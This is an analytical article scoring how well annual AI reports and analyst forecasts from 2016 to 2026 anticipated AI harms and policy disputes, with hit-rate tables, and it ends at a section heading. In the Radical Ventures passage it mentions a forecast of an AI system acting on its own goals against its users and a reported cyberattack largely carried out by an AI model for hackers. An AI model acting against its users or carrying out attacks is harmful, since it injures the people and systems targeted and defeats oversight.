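# How well annual AI reports foresaw AI's harms and policy fights, 2016 to 2026

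## The reports and how their claims can be scored

Annual reports on artificial intelligence (AI) review what the technology can do, who builds and funds it, what harm it does, and what governments and companies should do about it. The genre took shape between 2016 and 2018, when a research institute, a university and an investor each started a series, and industry analysts added AI to the predictions they already sold to business clients. By 2026 many of the harms and policy fights the reports covered had reached courts, regulators and parliaments, so readers can now compare the reports with what happened. However, the reports contain different kinds of claims, and only some of them can turn out true or false.

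### Who writes the reports and who pays for them

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, traces its series to a symposium in July 2016. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired it with two offices of the Obama White House (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017, *AI Now 2017 Report*), and a report on the discussion came out the same year. Crawford and Whittaker then founded the institute at New York University, and it published a report every year through 2019. As late as 2018, both founders still listed their Google and Microsoft affiliations on the title page, so some of the industry's sharpest critics also worked for it. The institute has been independent since mid-2022, relies on foundation grants and takes no money from corporate donors. Its current leaders, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, revived the series with a "landscape"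 report in April 2023 and another in 2025.

AI Now's reports have always dealt with much the same questions, who gains power from AI and who is harmed by its errors. The 2017 report divided the subject into labour, bias, civil liberties and ethics codes. *AI Now 2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) put the economic and political power of the largest technology companies at the centre. The reports contain warnings and recommendations but hardly any forecasts. The 2017 and 2018 reports each made ten recommendations, none with a deadline.

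Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist whose firm Air Street Capital invests in AI companies, has published the State of AI Report every year since 2018, in the early years with the investor Ian Hogarth. The report is a long slide deck on research, industry and politics that ends with a short list of predictions for the next twelve months. Benaich also publicly grades the previous year's predictions, and the next section uses his grades to calculate the hit rate.

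Stanford University houses two series. The AI Index began in 2017, and its ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), came out in April 2026. HAI is the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The Index's editors collect and chart data on research, investment, incidents, laws and public opinion, and they seldom forecast anything. They present the Index as independent in a field where interested parties produce much of the data. Most of the steering committee are academics, but it also includes people from Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and JPMorgan Chase, and some of the data come from McKinsey, LinkedIn and GitHub. These ties may affect which numbers the editors can get and choose to print, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

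The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist, and Mary Horvitz endowed at Stanford. Its expert panels report only every five years, in 2016, 2021 and November 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, each panel answers a fixed list of questions, now twelve, about advances, opportunities and dangers, and compares developments with the previous panel's assessments. The 2026 panel concluded that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would stand, and that risks once confined to science fiction had begun to emerge.

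Gartner and Forrester are research firms that sell advice to companies that buy technology and to many that make it. Both publish predictions every autumn, often giving the percentage of large firms that will have done something by a certain year. Their analysts want to tell corporate buyers what to plan for, so they mostly cover social harm as a business risk.

### Forecasts, warnings and recommendations

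A dated forecast states that a named event will happen by a certain time, so anyone can mark it right or wrong once that time has passed. Muehlhauser (2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that went back to the original sources of early AI predictions, includes an example from 1957, when the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. No computer was champion by 1967, so the forecast counts as a miss, even though a computer first beat a reigning champion in a match in 1997.

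Benaich marks each of his own forecasts as a hit if it came true, a partial if it came true in part, and a miss if it did not come true in time. With *h* hits, *p* partials and *m* misses, the strict hit rate is *h* / (*h* + *p* + *m*). The half-credit rate counts each partial as half a hit, so it is (*h* + *p*/2) / (*h* + *p* + *m*). Ten forecasts with five hits, two partials and three misses thus score 50% strictly and 60% with half credit. A wide gap between the two rates is a reason to check how generously the author awards partials. Neither rate accounts for difficulty, so an author who predicts every year that large companies will release larger models will score very well without telling readers anything useful.

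A warning is a statement that a harm is growing or likely, with no date. Because the harm could still arrive later, a warning can't be scored as a miss, but it can be scored on how precisely and how early it described the harm. Each case has a reference event, which is a law, lawsuit, official inquiry or published measurement showing that the harm or policy fight had clearly arrived. The lead time runs from the first specific mention in a report to that event.

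A recommendation is a statement of what governments or companies should do, so it cannot be true or false. Its adoption shows only that the report had influence or that officials came to agree with it for their own reasons, not that the report was accurate. But most recommendations rest on a factual premise, which can be wrong. The fair approach is to grade that premise as a warning and record separately what happened to the advice.

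The AI Index doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because a chart of last year's data predicts nothing. A trend in the Index counts as a warning only where the text singles it out as worrying, not where it merely appears as a figure in a table. For example, the 2024 and 2025 editions pointed out that AI developers report results on capability tests far more consistently than on safety and fairness tests, and Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 edition, found that the gap remained.

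### The case grades

Later sections cover eight harms or policy fights and grade every series on each one. A series gets "foresaw" if its authors named the specific harm or fight, and what would drive it, at least a year before the reference event. It gets "partly foresaw" if they had the right subject but the wrong mechanism, actor or timing. For example, a correct and specific warning given only eight months ahead is graded "partly foresaw" because of its timing. "Silent" means that they made no specific mention before the event. General remarks about ethics or risk do not count as a mention. "Wrong" means that they predicted the opposite or raised a false alarm by presenting as imminent a harm that did not arrive in the form or at the scale described.

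Each case ends with a table that has a row for each report and five columns: the report, its first specific mention of the matter, the lead time, the grade, and what happened to any recommendation. Reports with no such mention stay in the table, but not every omission is equally significant. A yearly series can cover new matters every twelve months, whereas an AI100 panel that reported in 2021 could not cover anything that came up in 2022 until 2026. AI Now published no annual report between 2019 and 2023, when large language models became commercial products.

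### A worked example: truth in advertising

In December 2018, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) recommended in *AI Now Report 2018* that consumer protection agencies apply truth-in-advertising laws to AI products and services. They argued that hype about AI was growing and that the gap between marketing promises and actual performance was widening with it, harming individual and commercial customers. They also argued that vendors should face high standards for what they promise, especially where the scientific evidence is thin. The AI Now Institute (2018) put the idea in the first line of its announcement. The 2017 recommendations contain nothing on advertising, so the first specific mention dates from December 2018.

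The reference event is Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, announced on 25 September 2024. According to FTC (2024), DoNotPay sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot matched a human lawyer, and agreed to pay $193,000. Three businesses, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, promised customers large incomes from online shops that AI would supposedly help to run. The agency said customers lost at least $25 million to Ascend and more than $15.9 million to FBA Machine. The fifth company, Rytr, sold an AI writing assistant that could produce unlimited customer reviews containing details its users had never supplied.

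DoNotPay fits the 2018 text almost exactly, because a vendor made a strong claim for an AI product and had no evidence behind it. The three shop schemes fit less closely. According to *Rewriting Rytr*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff themselves described them as old-fashioned business-opportunity scams, and AI was mainly the new bait. Even so, the agency's explanation was that firms had "seized on the hype surrounding AI", which is the driver that Whittaker and colleagues had named. Rytr does not fit at all, because the complaint concerned what customers might do with the tool, and nobody accused the company of exaggerating how well it worked.

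On the definitions above, AI Now's grade is "foresaw", because it named the harm and its driver five years and nine months ahead. The grade is less impressive because AI Now was not a bystander. In November 2021 the FTC announced that Whittaker, Kak and Myers West were joining it as senior advisers on AI, in an informal strategy group within its Office of Policy Planning. Whittaker and Myers West had both co-written the 2018 report. The institute describes the invitation as "a significant opportunity for impact". InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups, relays a more critical account from the Daily Wire, which reported that AI Now and several organisations funded by the Omidyar Network used their influence to place staff with regulators.

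The evidence that the advisers brought about the sweep is incomplete, however. Kak and Myers West write that ChatGPT came out in their last month at the agency, so they left around the end of 2022, nearly two years before the sweep. When the appointments became public, Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) interpreted them as a sign of more attention to technologies like facial recognition and did not mention advertising. The FTC already had the legal power it needed, and its chair, Lina Khan, presented the sweep as ordinary law applied to a new product. The commission also approved four of the five cases by five votes to none, with the support of its two Republican members. The advisers had access and probably helped to make AI a priority, but it is a guess that they caused these particular cases.

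When an agency adopts advice from an author who has worked there, the adoption is not independent evidence that the author saw something coming. A warning that helps prevent its own harm may also look like a false alarm later, so scoring a case has to account for any law that intervened. Kak and Myers West recall that in 2018 the spread of facial recognition seemed well under way, until local campaigns pressed officials into passing bans.

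What happened after the sweep separates the recommendation from the rest of the FTC's programme. The FTC had voted three to two on Rytr, with Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson against. Ferguson later became chair, and on 22 December 2025 the agency set the Rytr order aside. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, a commentary from the law firm Covington, reports that the commissioners now held that the alleged facts broke no law and that the order burdened innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It also notes Ferguson's view that the agency should keep using its deception powers against companies that misrepresent what their AI can do.

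It has done so. In April 2026 Ferguson defended such cases before Congress as a way to help the AI market grow, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders worth $930,000 against Cox Media Group and two other firms over an "Active Listening" AI marketing service. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, judged that scrutiny of misleading AI claims had, if anything, intensified. Only the part of the sweep that AI Now had asked for survived the change of administration, which is modest evidence that the recommendation rested on something wider than one chair's agenda.

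Officials can also use an adopted idea for purposes its proponents did not intend. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the FTC has proposed a policy under which companies risk a deception case if they steer their models' outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. AI Now had wanted deception law to add to the regulation of AI, but the proposed policy would use it against some of that regulation.

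In the form that closes each case, AI Now's row looks like this:

| Report | First specific mention | Lead time | Grade | Fate of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | December 2018 | 5 years 9 months | Foresaw | Adopted from 2024, after two of the authors had advised the agency; Rytr order set aside in 2025; cases over false AI claims continue |

### Where scoring goes wrong

The most obvious danger is hindsight, because anyone who knows what happened will find sentences that seem to predict it. Muehlhauser tried to guard against this by asking whether he would have found the critics of early AI optimism convincing at the time. He guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have persuaded him, but was not confident. It helps to define "foresaw" before looking at any report, and to count only text published before the reference event.

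Vague predictions are easy to reinterpret in hindsight. The AI100 panel ended its 2026 takeaways by saying that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five did. It is hard to imagine an event that would refute this, so a claim like this can't be scored as right or wrong.

Judging a group by its most quoted lines can also mislead. Simon famously predicted in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser found that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, which makes the prediction much less extreme. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed an even more extreme forecast to Marvin Minsky, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied having said it. Collections of forecasts are also unrepresentative. About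 70% of the forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and the interviewees of one blogger. Checking the same reports in every case, and recording when they don't mention a topic, removes some of this distortion. Some remains because the eight cases were themselves selected, and they lean towards harms that did occur.

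A report can also get credit for foresight when it only describes the present. Whittaker and colleagues opened their 2018 report with a long list of that year's scandals, including leaked documents in which IBM's Watson gave "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatment recommendations. Companies were therefore already overselling AI when the report warned about it. The "foresaw" rating in the worked example is based on the later spread of overselling to consumers and the enforcement that followed. If a harm was already in the news, a report needs to have added something, such as the harm's later scale, a new cause or the legal fight to come.

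Incident counts can make a warning about AI look more accurate than it was. The most cited figure comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive, launched in 2020, of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. But human editors review each submission, and they draw on sources that favour English-language media and prominent events. They also keep adding cases to past years, so the totals change. Counts built on media reports probably miss many incidents as well, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. More journalists covering AI would raise the count even if AI caused no more harm than before, and so would more people using AI.

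Incident counts depend heavily on method. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor that scans news in many languages, and it found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the Incident Database has for all of 2025. Both counts have risen steeply, which is some evidence that incidents are increasing, although both depend on news coverage. A survey that the AI Index ran with McKinsey does not, and it shows a pattern that the headline count of 362 does not reveal. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. On that evidence, incidents became more frequent in organisations that already had them and did not spread to a larger share of organisations.

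## The scorecards that investors and analysts publish on themselves

Nathan Benaich publicly marks each of his dated forecasts once its year is up. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, the current scorecard on its website, lists 69 marked forecasts from the 2018 to 2025 editions, each with a topic and a one-line reason for the mark. It has 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, for a strict hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials.

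### Eight years of marks

Benaich's team aims to write forecasts that anyone can check within about a year, with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Some fall short, such as one of the nine forecasts for 2027, which reads only "AGI 2027" and gives no test for when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, would have arrived. The team grades a forecast as partial when it pointed the right way but failed a specific condition, for instance because the event happened at a different size or involved a different company. The team grades its own forecasts, and on the State of AI Report's accuracy page it advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

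| Edition | Forecasts | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
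| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The forecasts have not become more accurate with practice. The best year, 2019, had only six forecasts, and the latest year had the fewest full hits. One reason for the drop is that two of the 2025 forecasts each combined two events. Benaich forecast that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. He also forecast that opposition to data centres would sweep the US and sway elections in 2026. Trump issued an order against state laws, and the opposition spread, but when the 2026 edition came out, no court had ruled on the order and the midterms had not yet taken place. If each half of such a forecast has a 60% chance and the halves are independent, both come true only 36% of the time, so joint forecasts tend to be only partly right.

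A 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because Benaich does not attach probabilities to his forecasts. If he thought each one had about an even chance, 48% is almost exactly what he should have got, but if he was confident in them, it is poor. He argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the forecasts name events that rarely happen in a given year, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That is fair for most of the list, but in four forecasts he predicted, more or less, that things would stay as they were: self-driving cars would remain at the research stage, deep learning would stay dominant, nobody would seriously challenge the chipmaker NVIDIA, and global governance would make little progress. Three of these were hits and one was a partial hit. Without them, the strict rate falls only to 46%.

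Benaich's team also analysed the results by topic in July 2026, before marking the 2025 forecasts. The team concluded that it was better at predicting the technology and the companies that build it than at predicting what dealmakers and governments would do within twelve months. The table below counts all 69 forecasts by their labels on the current scorecard.

| Topic | Forecasts | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
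|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 64% | 68% |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 56% | 64% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 43% | 64% |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 63% |
| Media | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Talent and tools | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 29% | 43% |
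| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% | 38% |

The State of AI Report's team says its misses were usually wrong about timing but right about direction. In 2023 it forecast that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked that a miss a year later, and the report's page describes the forecast as since "overtaken by events". In other misses, the team picked the right trend but the wrong company. It expected Apple's research to drive AI that runs on personal devices. Apple did ship such features, but its research did not drive the field. The team also admits to underrating investors' enthusiasm. It forecast that funding for humanoid robots would dry up because the companies had no product that customers wanted, but investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025.

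The team accepts that a forecast that comes true late should count as a miss. "Right direction, wrong year" is an easy defence, because a forecast that something will grow usually comes true eventually. But for someone who wants notice of a coming policy fight, an early forecast may be more useful than one that comes true on time. The 2018 forecast that Asian chip supplies would become part of the US-China trade war is a miss on the scorecard, yet chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. The same forecast can therefore fail on a scorecard that allows one year and do well when graded on lead time.

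### The record on governance

Harms and policy fights are a small part of what Benaich forecasts. The forecasts nearest to them carry the labels policy, safety or geopolitics, and a separate count from the scorecard gives these totals:

| Group | Forecasts | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, safety and geopolitics | 18 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 39% | 56% |
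| All other topics | 51 | 26 | 7 | 18 | 51% | 58% |

Benaich appears to be worse at forecasting governance than other topics by the strict rates, but the half-credit rates show hardly any difference. The two measures differ because a third of the governance forecasts were graded partial, compared with about a seventh of the others.

Eighteen governance forecasts are too few to show whether Benaich is less accurate on governance than on other subjects. For 7 hits out of 18, the 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying hit rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 20% to 61% (by the Wilson method, which suits small samples). For the other 51 forecasts it is about 38% to 64%, which lies mostly inside the first range. The gap between the strict hit rates is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13. Reliably detecting a true gap of that size would take some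 260 forecasts in each group, and Benaich has been making about two governance forecasts a year.

The labels also affect the hit rates. The forecast about chips and the trade war is labelled "hardware", although it is about policy, while a forecast that a Chinese laboratory would make a research breakthrough counts as geopolitics. Swapping those two labels lowers the governance group to 6 hits out of 18, or 33%, and raises the others to 53%, a 20-point gap that could still be due to chance. The forecasts are also not independent, because several recent ones depend on the same Trump administration.

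### Some generous marks

Since the team marks its own forecasts, a few of the governance marks are worth checking. In 2018 it forecast that a major research institution would "go dark", meaning stop publishing key work openly, "due to geopolitical concerns". The scorecard counts this as a hit and cites two cases, but neither organisation gave geopolitics as its main reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, announced in November 2018 that it would keep its results private by default, mainly because it worried that publication might speed up the development of dangerous AI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, citing malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It still published a paper and a smaller version, and released the full model that November.

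Neither organisation gave rivalry between states as its reason for withholding work. Fear of machine-written disinformation is arguably geopolitical in a broad sense, but that argument doesn't cover MIRI. Under the team's own rules this looks like a partial, because two institutions did withhold work but the condition about motive wasn't met. MIRI was also small, so "major research institution" is a generous description.

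The 2023 edition forecast "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments". In October 2024 the team marked this a hit, saying the commitments from the international AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul were still voluntary. Its one-line explanation did not mention the legally binding AI convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, had opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the convention that day.

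The hit is defensible. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, none had done so when the forecast was marked, and this one leaves governments much freedom in how they apply it to private companies. "Limited progress" is also vague enough to allow for one treaty. But the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* defends the hit with a different test. It says the summits produced "no binding global enforcement regime", whereas the original forecast was about anything beyond voluntary commitments. A binding treaty with weak enforcement counts against the original wording but not the later one, so a partial seems fairer here as well. The forecast was also one of the four that said little would change, and the team warns on its own page that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

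Another governance mark is harder to defend. In 2023 the team forecast that a generative AI media company would face an investigation over misuse during the 2024 US election campaign. It awarded a partial, explaining "Not yet, but there's still time". Two research forecasts from the same edition had also not come true, but the team marked both as misses, with reasons that began "Not yet" and "Not quite yet". A forecast about money for AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, is a hit only if Anthropic, which sells commercial models, counts as a "dedicated" alignment organisation. The team also says that it never edits the wording of a forecast, but according to the scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened a forecast that a large AI company would acquire a chip company to include building one, and then marked it a hit.

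If the two hits become partials and the election forecast becomes a miss, the governance group has 5 hits, 7 partials and 6 misses. Its strict rate drops from 39% to 28%, and its half-credit rate from 56% to 47%. The full record changes little, from 48% to 45% strict and from 57% to 55% with half credit. These corrections are one-sided because they come from a search for generous marks, and Benaich's team sometimes grades itself harshly. It gave only a partial to a 2022 forecast that NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with a company working towards artificial general intelligence, because NVIDIA had invested in several such companies.

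### Forrester and Radical Ventures

Forrester, the analyst firm, reviews its predictions each autumn but chooses which ones to discuss. *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2024?* (2024) covers six, with three hits, two misses and one that the firm left undecided. *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025) covers another six, with four hits and two misses. Six predictions a year are probably a small share of the total, since the reports described in Forrester's *Predictions 2026* (2025) cover 29 roles, regions and industries. A hit rate calculated from them would mostly reflect which predictions the firm chose to review.

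The evidence behind the marks varies a lot. One hit was easy to check, because the satellite internet service Starlink passed six million subscribers in June 2025, as the firm had forecast. The firm also claimed a hit for its forecast that 60% of employees would be trained in prompt engineering, or writing good instructions for AI. Its evidence was its own survey, in which 61% of information workers had received some training in using AI at work, a wider category than prompt engineering. It also marked as a hit its forecast that three out of four companies that tried to build ambitious AI agents by themselves would fail. It cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report that 95% of organisations investing in generative AI saw no return, and estimated that agents were "in the same ballpark". The MIT figure does not separate companies that built agents alone from those that bought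 them.

The firm is more candid about some misses. It forecast that AI projects would raise productivity and creative problem-solving by 50%, and conceded a year later that its bullishness had clouded its judgement.

Forrester also grades its predictions before the year is over. Its 2025 review counted as correct the prediction that TikTok would be neither banned nor sold in the US that year, commenting "So far, so true", although a sale was under negotiation and the December deadline had not yet passed. Forrester grades early because clients want next year's predictions in autumn. Its predictions for 2027 came out on 21 October 2026, according to its *Featured Blogs* page, ten weeks before 2026 ended.

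Three of the twelve reviewed predictions concern harm or regulation. Forrester forecast that a major data provider would face legal action over privacy, and two did. ZoomInfo agreed to pay nearly $30 million and Oracle $115 million. The second prediction, about TikTok, concerned regulation but had little to do with AI. The third was that the biggest cloud companies would miss their carbon targets but still lower their emissions from the year before. Forrester marked it a miss because the emissions didn't fall. A later Forrester post, *Revisiting Our 2025 Cloud Predictions*, calls this the biggest miss among the cloud predictions and says only Microsoft had improved. None of the three predictions is about a person harmed by an AI system's decision or advice.

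Radical Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, marked five of its ten predictions for 2025 right and five wrong. Rob Toews, who writes them, has no category for partials, so he marked as wrong his forecast that robotaxis would win at least 10% of the ride-hailing market in five large US cities. Waymo's share was 24% in San Francisco, 16% in Phoenix and 13% in Los Angeles, but only 8% in Austin and 6% in Atlanta. Benaich would probably have given the forecast a partial, since his rules allow one when events approach a threshold without crossing it.

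Toews's loosely worded forecasts did better. He marked himself right on "major progress" towards AI systems that build better AI systems, while noting that nobody had got the idea to work yet. He was also right that there would be "serious efforts" to put data centres in space, which many readers had ridiculed. Such wording lets the author decide afterwards how much progress counts as major.

Two of Toews's ten forecasts concern harm or regulation. He forecast the first real AI safety incident, by which he meant a system acting on its own goals against its users' wishes, and marked this wrong. Anthropic had reported a cyberattack that its model Claude largely carried out for a group linked to the Chinese state, but Toews did not count it because the hackers had set the goals. He could have claimed a hit under a wider definition, so he marked himself strictly. His other forecast was that Trump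 and Elon Musk would fall out, with meaningful consequences for AI. They fell out in June 2025. As evidence of the consequences, Toews argued that Musk's absence left the White House with a hands-off approach to AI, though he conceded that this involved some speculation. He also wrote that Trump's December order banned states from regulating AI at all, but according to the State of AI Report's scorecard, the order worked through lawsuits and pressure on funding, which is much weaker than a ban.

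### Gartner's forecasts without a scorecard

In October 2019 Gartner, Forrester's larger competitor, made one of the earliest dated forecasts about AI regulation. It predicted that by 2023 at least four of the G7 countries would have "a self-regulating association for oversight of AI and machine learning designers" (Gartner, 2019). Daryl Plummer, the analyst who presented the predictions, pointed to failures in autonomous vehicles and aircraft that had already killed people. Gartner expected the public to demand protection, which would create pressure for legal liability. It also expected its clients to face slower development, more certification and documentation, and higher salaries for certified staff.

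Gartner's forecast looks like a clear miss. By the end of 2023, the G7 governments had agreed among themselves on an eleven-point code of conduct. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, quotes the G7 document as offering "voluntary guidance" to the organisations that develop the most advanced AI. The code created no professional body with power over AI designers in any of the seven countries. Gartner correctly reasoned that public alarm about AI failures would lead to demands for legal liability, but it predicted that the profession would respond by policing itself.

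Gartner continues to publish forecasts of harm with deadlines. At its October 2025 conference, it predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026 because companies had too few safeguards, and it advised clients to set aside money for damaging incidents (Gartner, 2025). Whether anyone can check the forecast will depend on who counts the claims, and on whether a claim must reach a court and blame AI as the main cause of a death.

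Gartner tells readers how to use these statements but not how often they come true. McCartney (2023), in *Gartner's Top Strategic Predictions for 2024 and Beyond*, advises executives to treat them as planning assumptions, to watch for early signs for or against them, and to expect the longer-range ones to fail more often. This is reasonable advice for contingency planning, since a company may want to prepare for an event with a 30% chance. But when Gartner writes that an event "will" happen by 2023, the client can't tell whether Gartner thinks the chance is 30% or 90%.

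One Gartner self-review did become public in the late 1990s. Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* reports that in 1997 the firm reviewed 400 of its planning assumptions from 1992 and judged 71% of them accurate, with rates from 68% for business software to 73% for operating systems. The review also found that Gartner had expected most leading software design tools to support a new style of programming by 1994, which took until 1998. Benaich's team later reported the same error of predicting changes too early in its own forecasts.

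Gartner's 71% accuracy in the 1990s and Benaich's 48% are not directly comparable, because Gartner's figure covers five-year trends in established markets and Benaich's covers named events within a year. Each publisher also sets its own standard. *How Accurate are Tech Predictions?*, from the analyst firm Nucleus Research, claims 94.2% accuracy over twelve years. theCUBE Research (2025) gives itself letter grades, and awarded a C to its forecast that technology spending would grow by 5%, when growth had stayed around 3%. The simplest explanation for such differences, given in the Computerworld article, is that analysts can get everything right by stating the obvious in general terms and everything wrong by being too specific.

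### A group forecast for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to general readers, avoids some of these problems. Its organisers asked every participant the same questions, requested numbers or probabilities, and set out in advance how they would determine the correct answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project after 2025 ended.

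The 421 participants came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they already followed the subject. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly of five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

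The survey had eleven questions. Five asked for the best score any AI would reach by the end of 2025 on a given benchmark, a standard test of ability. Four asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in a given area. The other two asked about the combined revenue of three AI companies and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About a third of participants chose to add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

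| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
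| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (annual rate) | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The group forecast AI capabilities well. Its median was almost exact on two benchmarks and within about 13 points on two others. It missed by 20 points only on Cybench, where some participants reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The forecast intervals for benchmarks also contained the outcome about as often as they should have, though this result is weaker than it looks because all the intervals for a question are judged against a single outcome. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, and forecasts made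 after that were much higher than earlier ones.

Participants were worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They predicted half the revenue the companies reached and three times the public concern pollsters found. Their revenue forecasts were too low partly because they started from an outdated figure, but when Epoch's analyst applied their usual growth rates to a better one, the result was still at most about $19 billion. Because they underestimated revenue and overestimated concern, general optimism or pessimism about AI can't explain both errors. Epoch's explanation is that participants had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

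On risk, the median participant gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same for models acting autonomously, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The median forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much. The biggest error was on weapons, where many participants did not believe that a model would soon give real help to people with only basic scientific training.

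The fourth risk question had no answer because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk areas in April 2025. Forecasts of harm generally face this difficulty. Outsiders could check the scores for the benchmark questions, but the risk questions depended on how a company classified its own products, and the company could change that classification. None of the eleven questions was about a law, a lawsuit or an injury to a particular group of people.

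### Harms that nobody tried to forecast

A hit rate covers only the subjects a forecaster chose. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from banks and political-risk firms and found that only 16% had named the event that later moved markets. Computerworld noticed a similar pattern among technology analysts in the 1990s. They were strong on mainframes and data storage, where there was a long record to extend, but many missed the World Wide Web.

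The forecasts on AI have the same gap. Benaich's 69 include several on chips and on deals between large companies, but none about facial recognition, layoffs, the surveillance of workers, or children who become attached to chatbots. Only one, on how strictly the European Union would apply its AI Act, relates even loosely to software that decides on benefits, bail or hiring. Forrester's twelve reviewed predictions and Radical Ventures' ten cover none of these subjects. A hit rate counts only the forecasts an author made, so a harm the author made no forecast about does not lower it.

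## Facial recognition and emotion recognition

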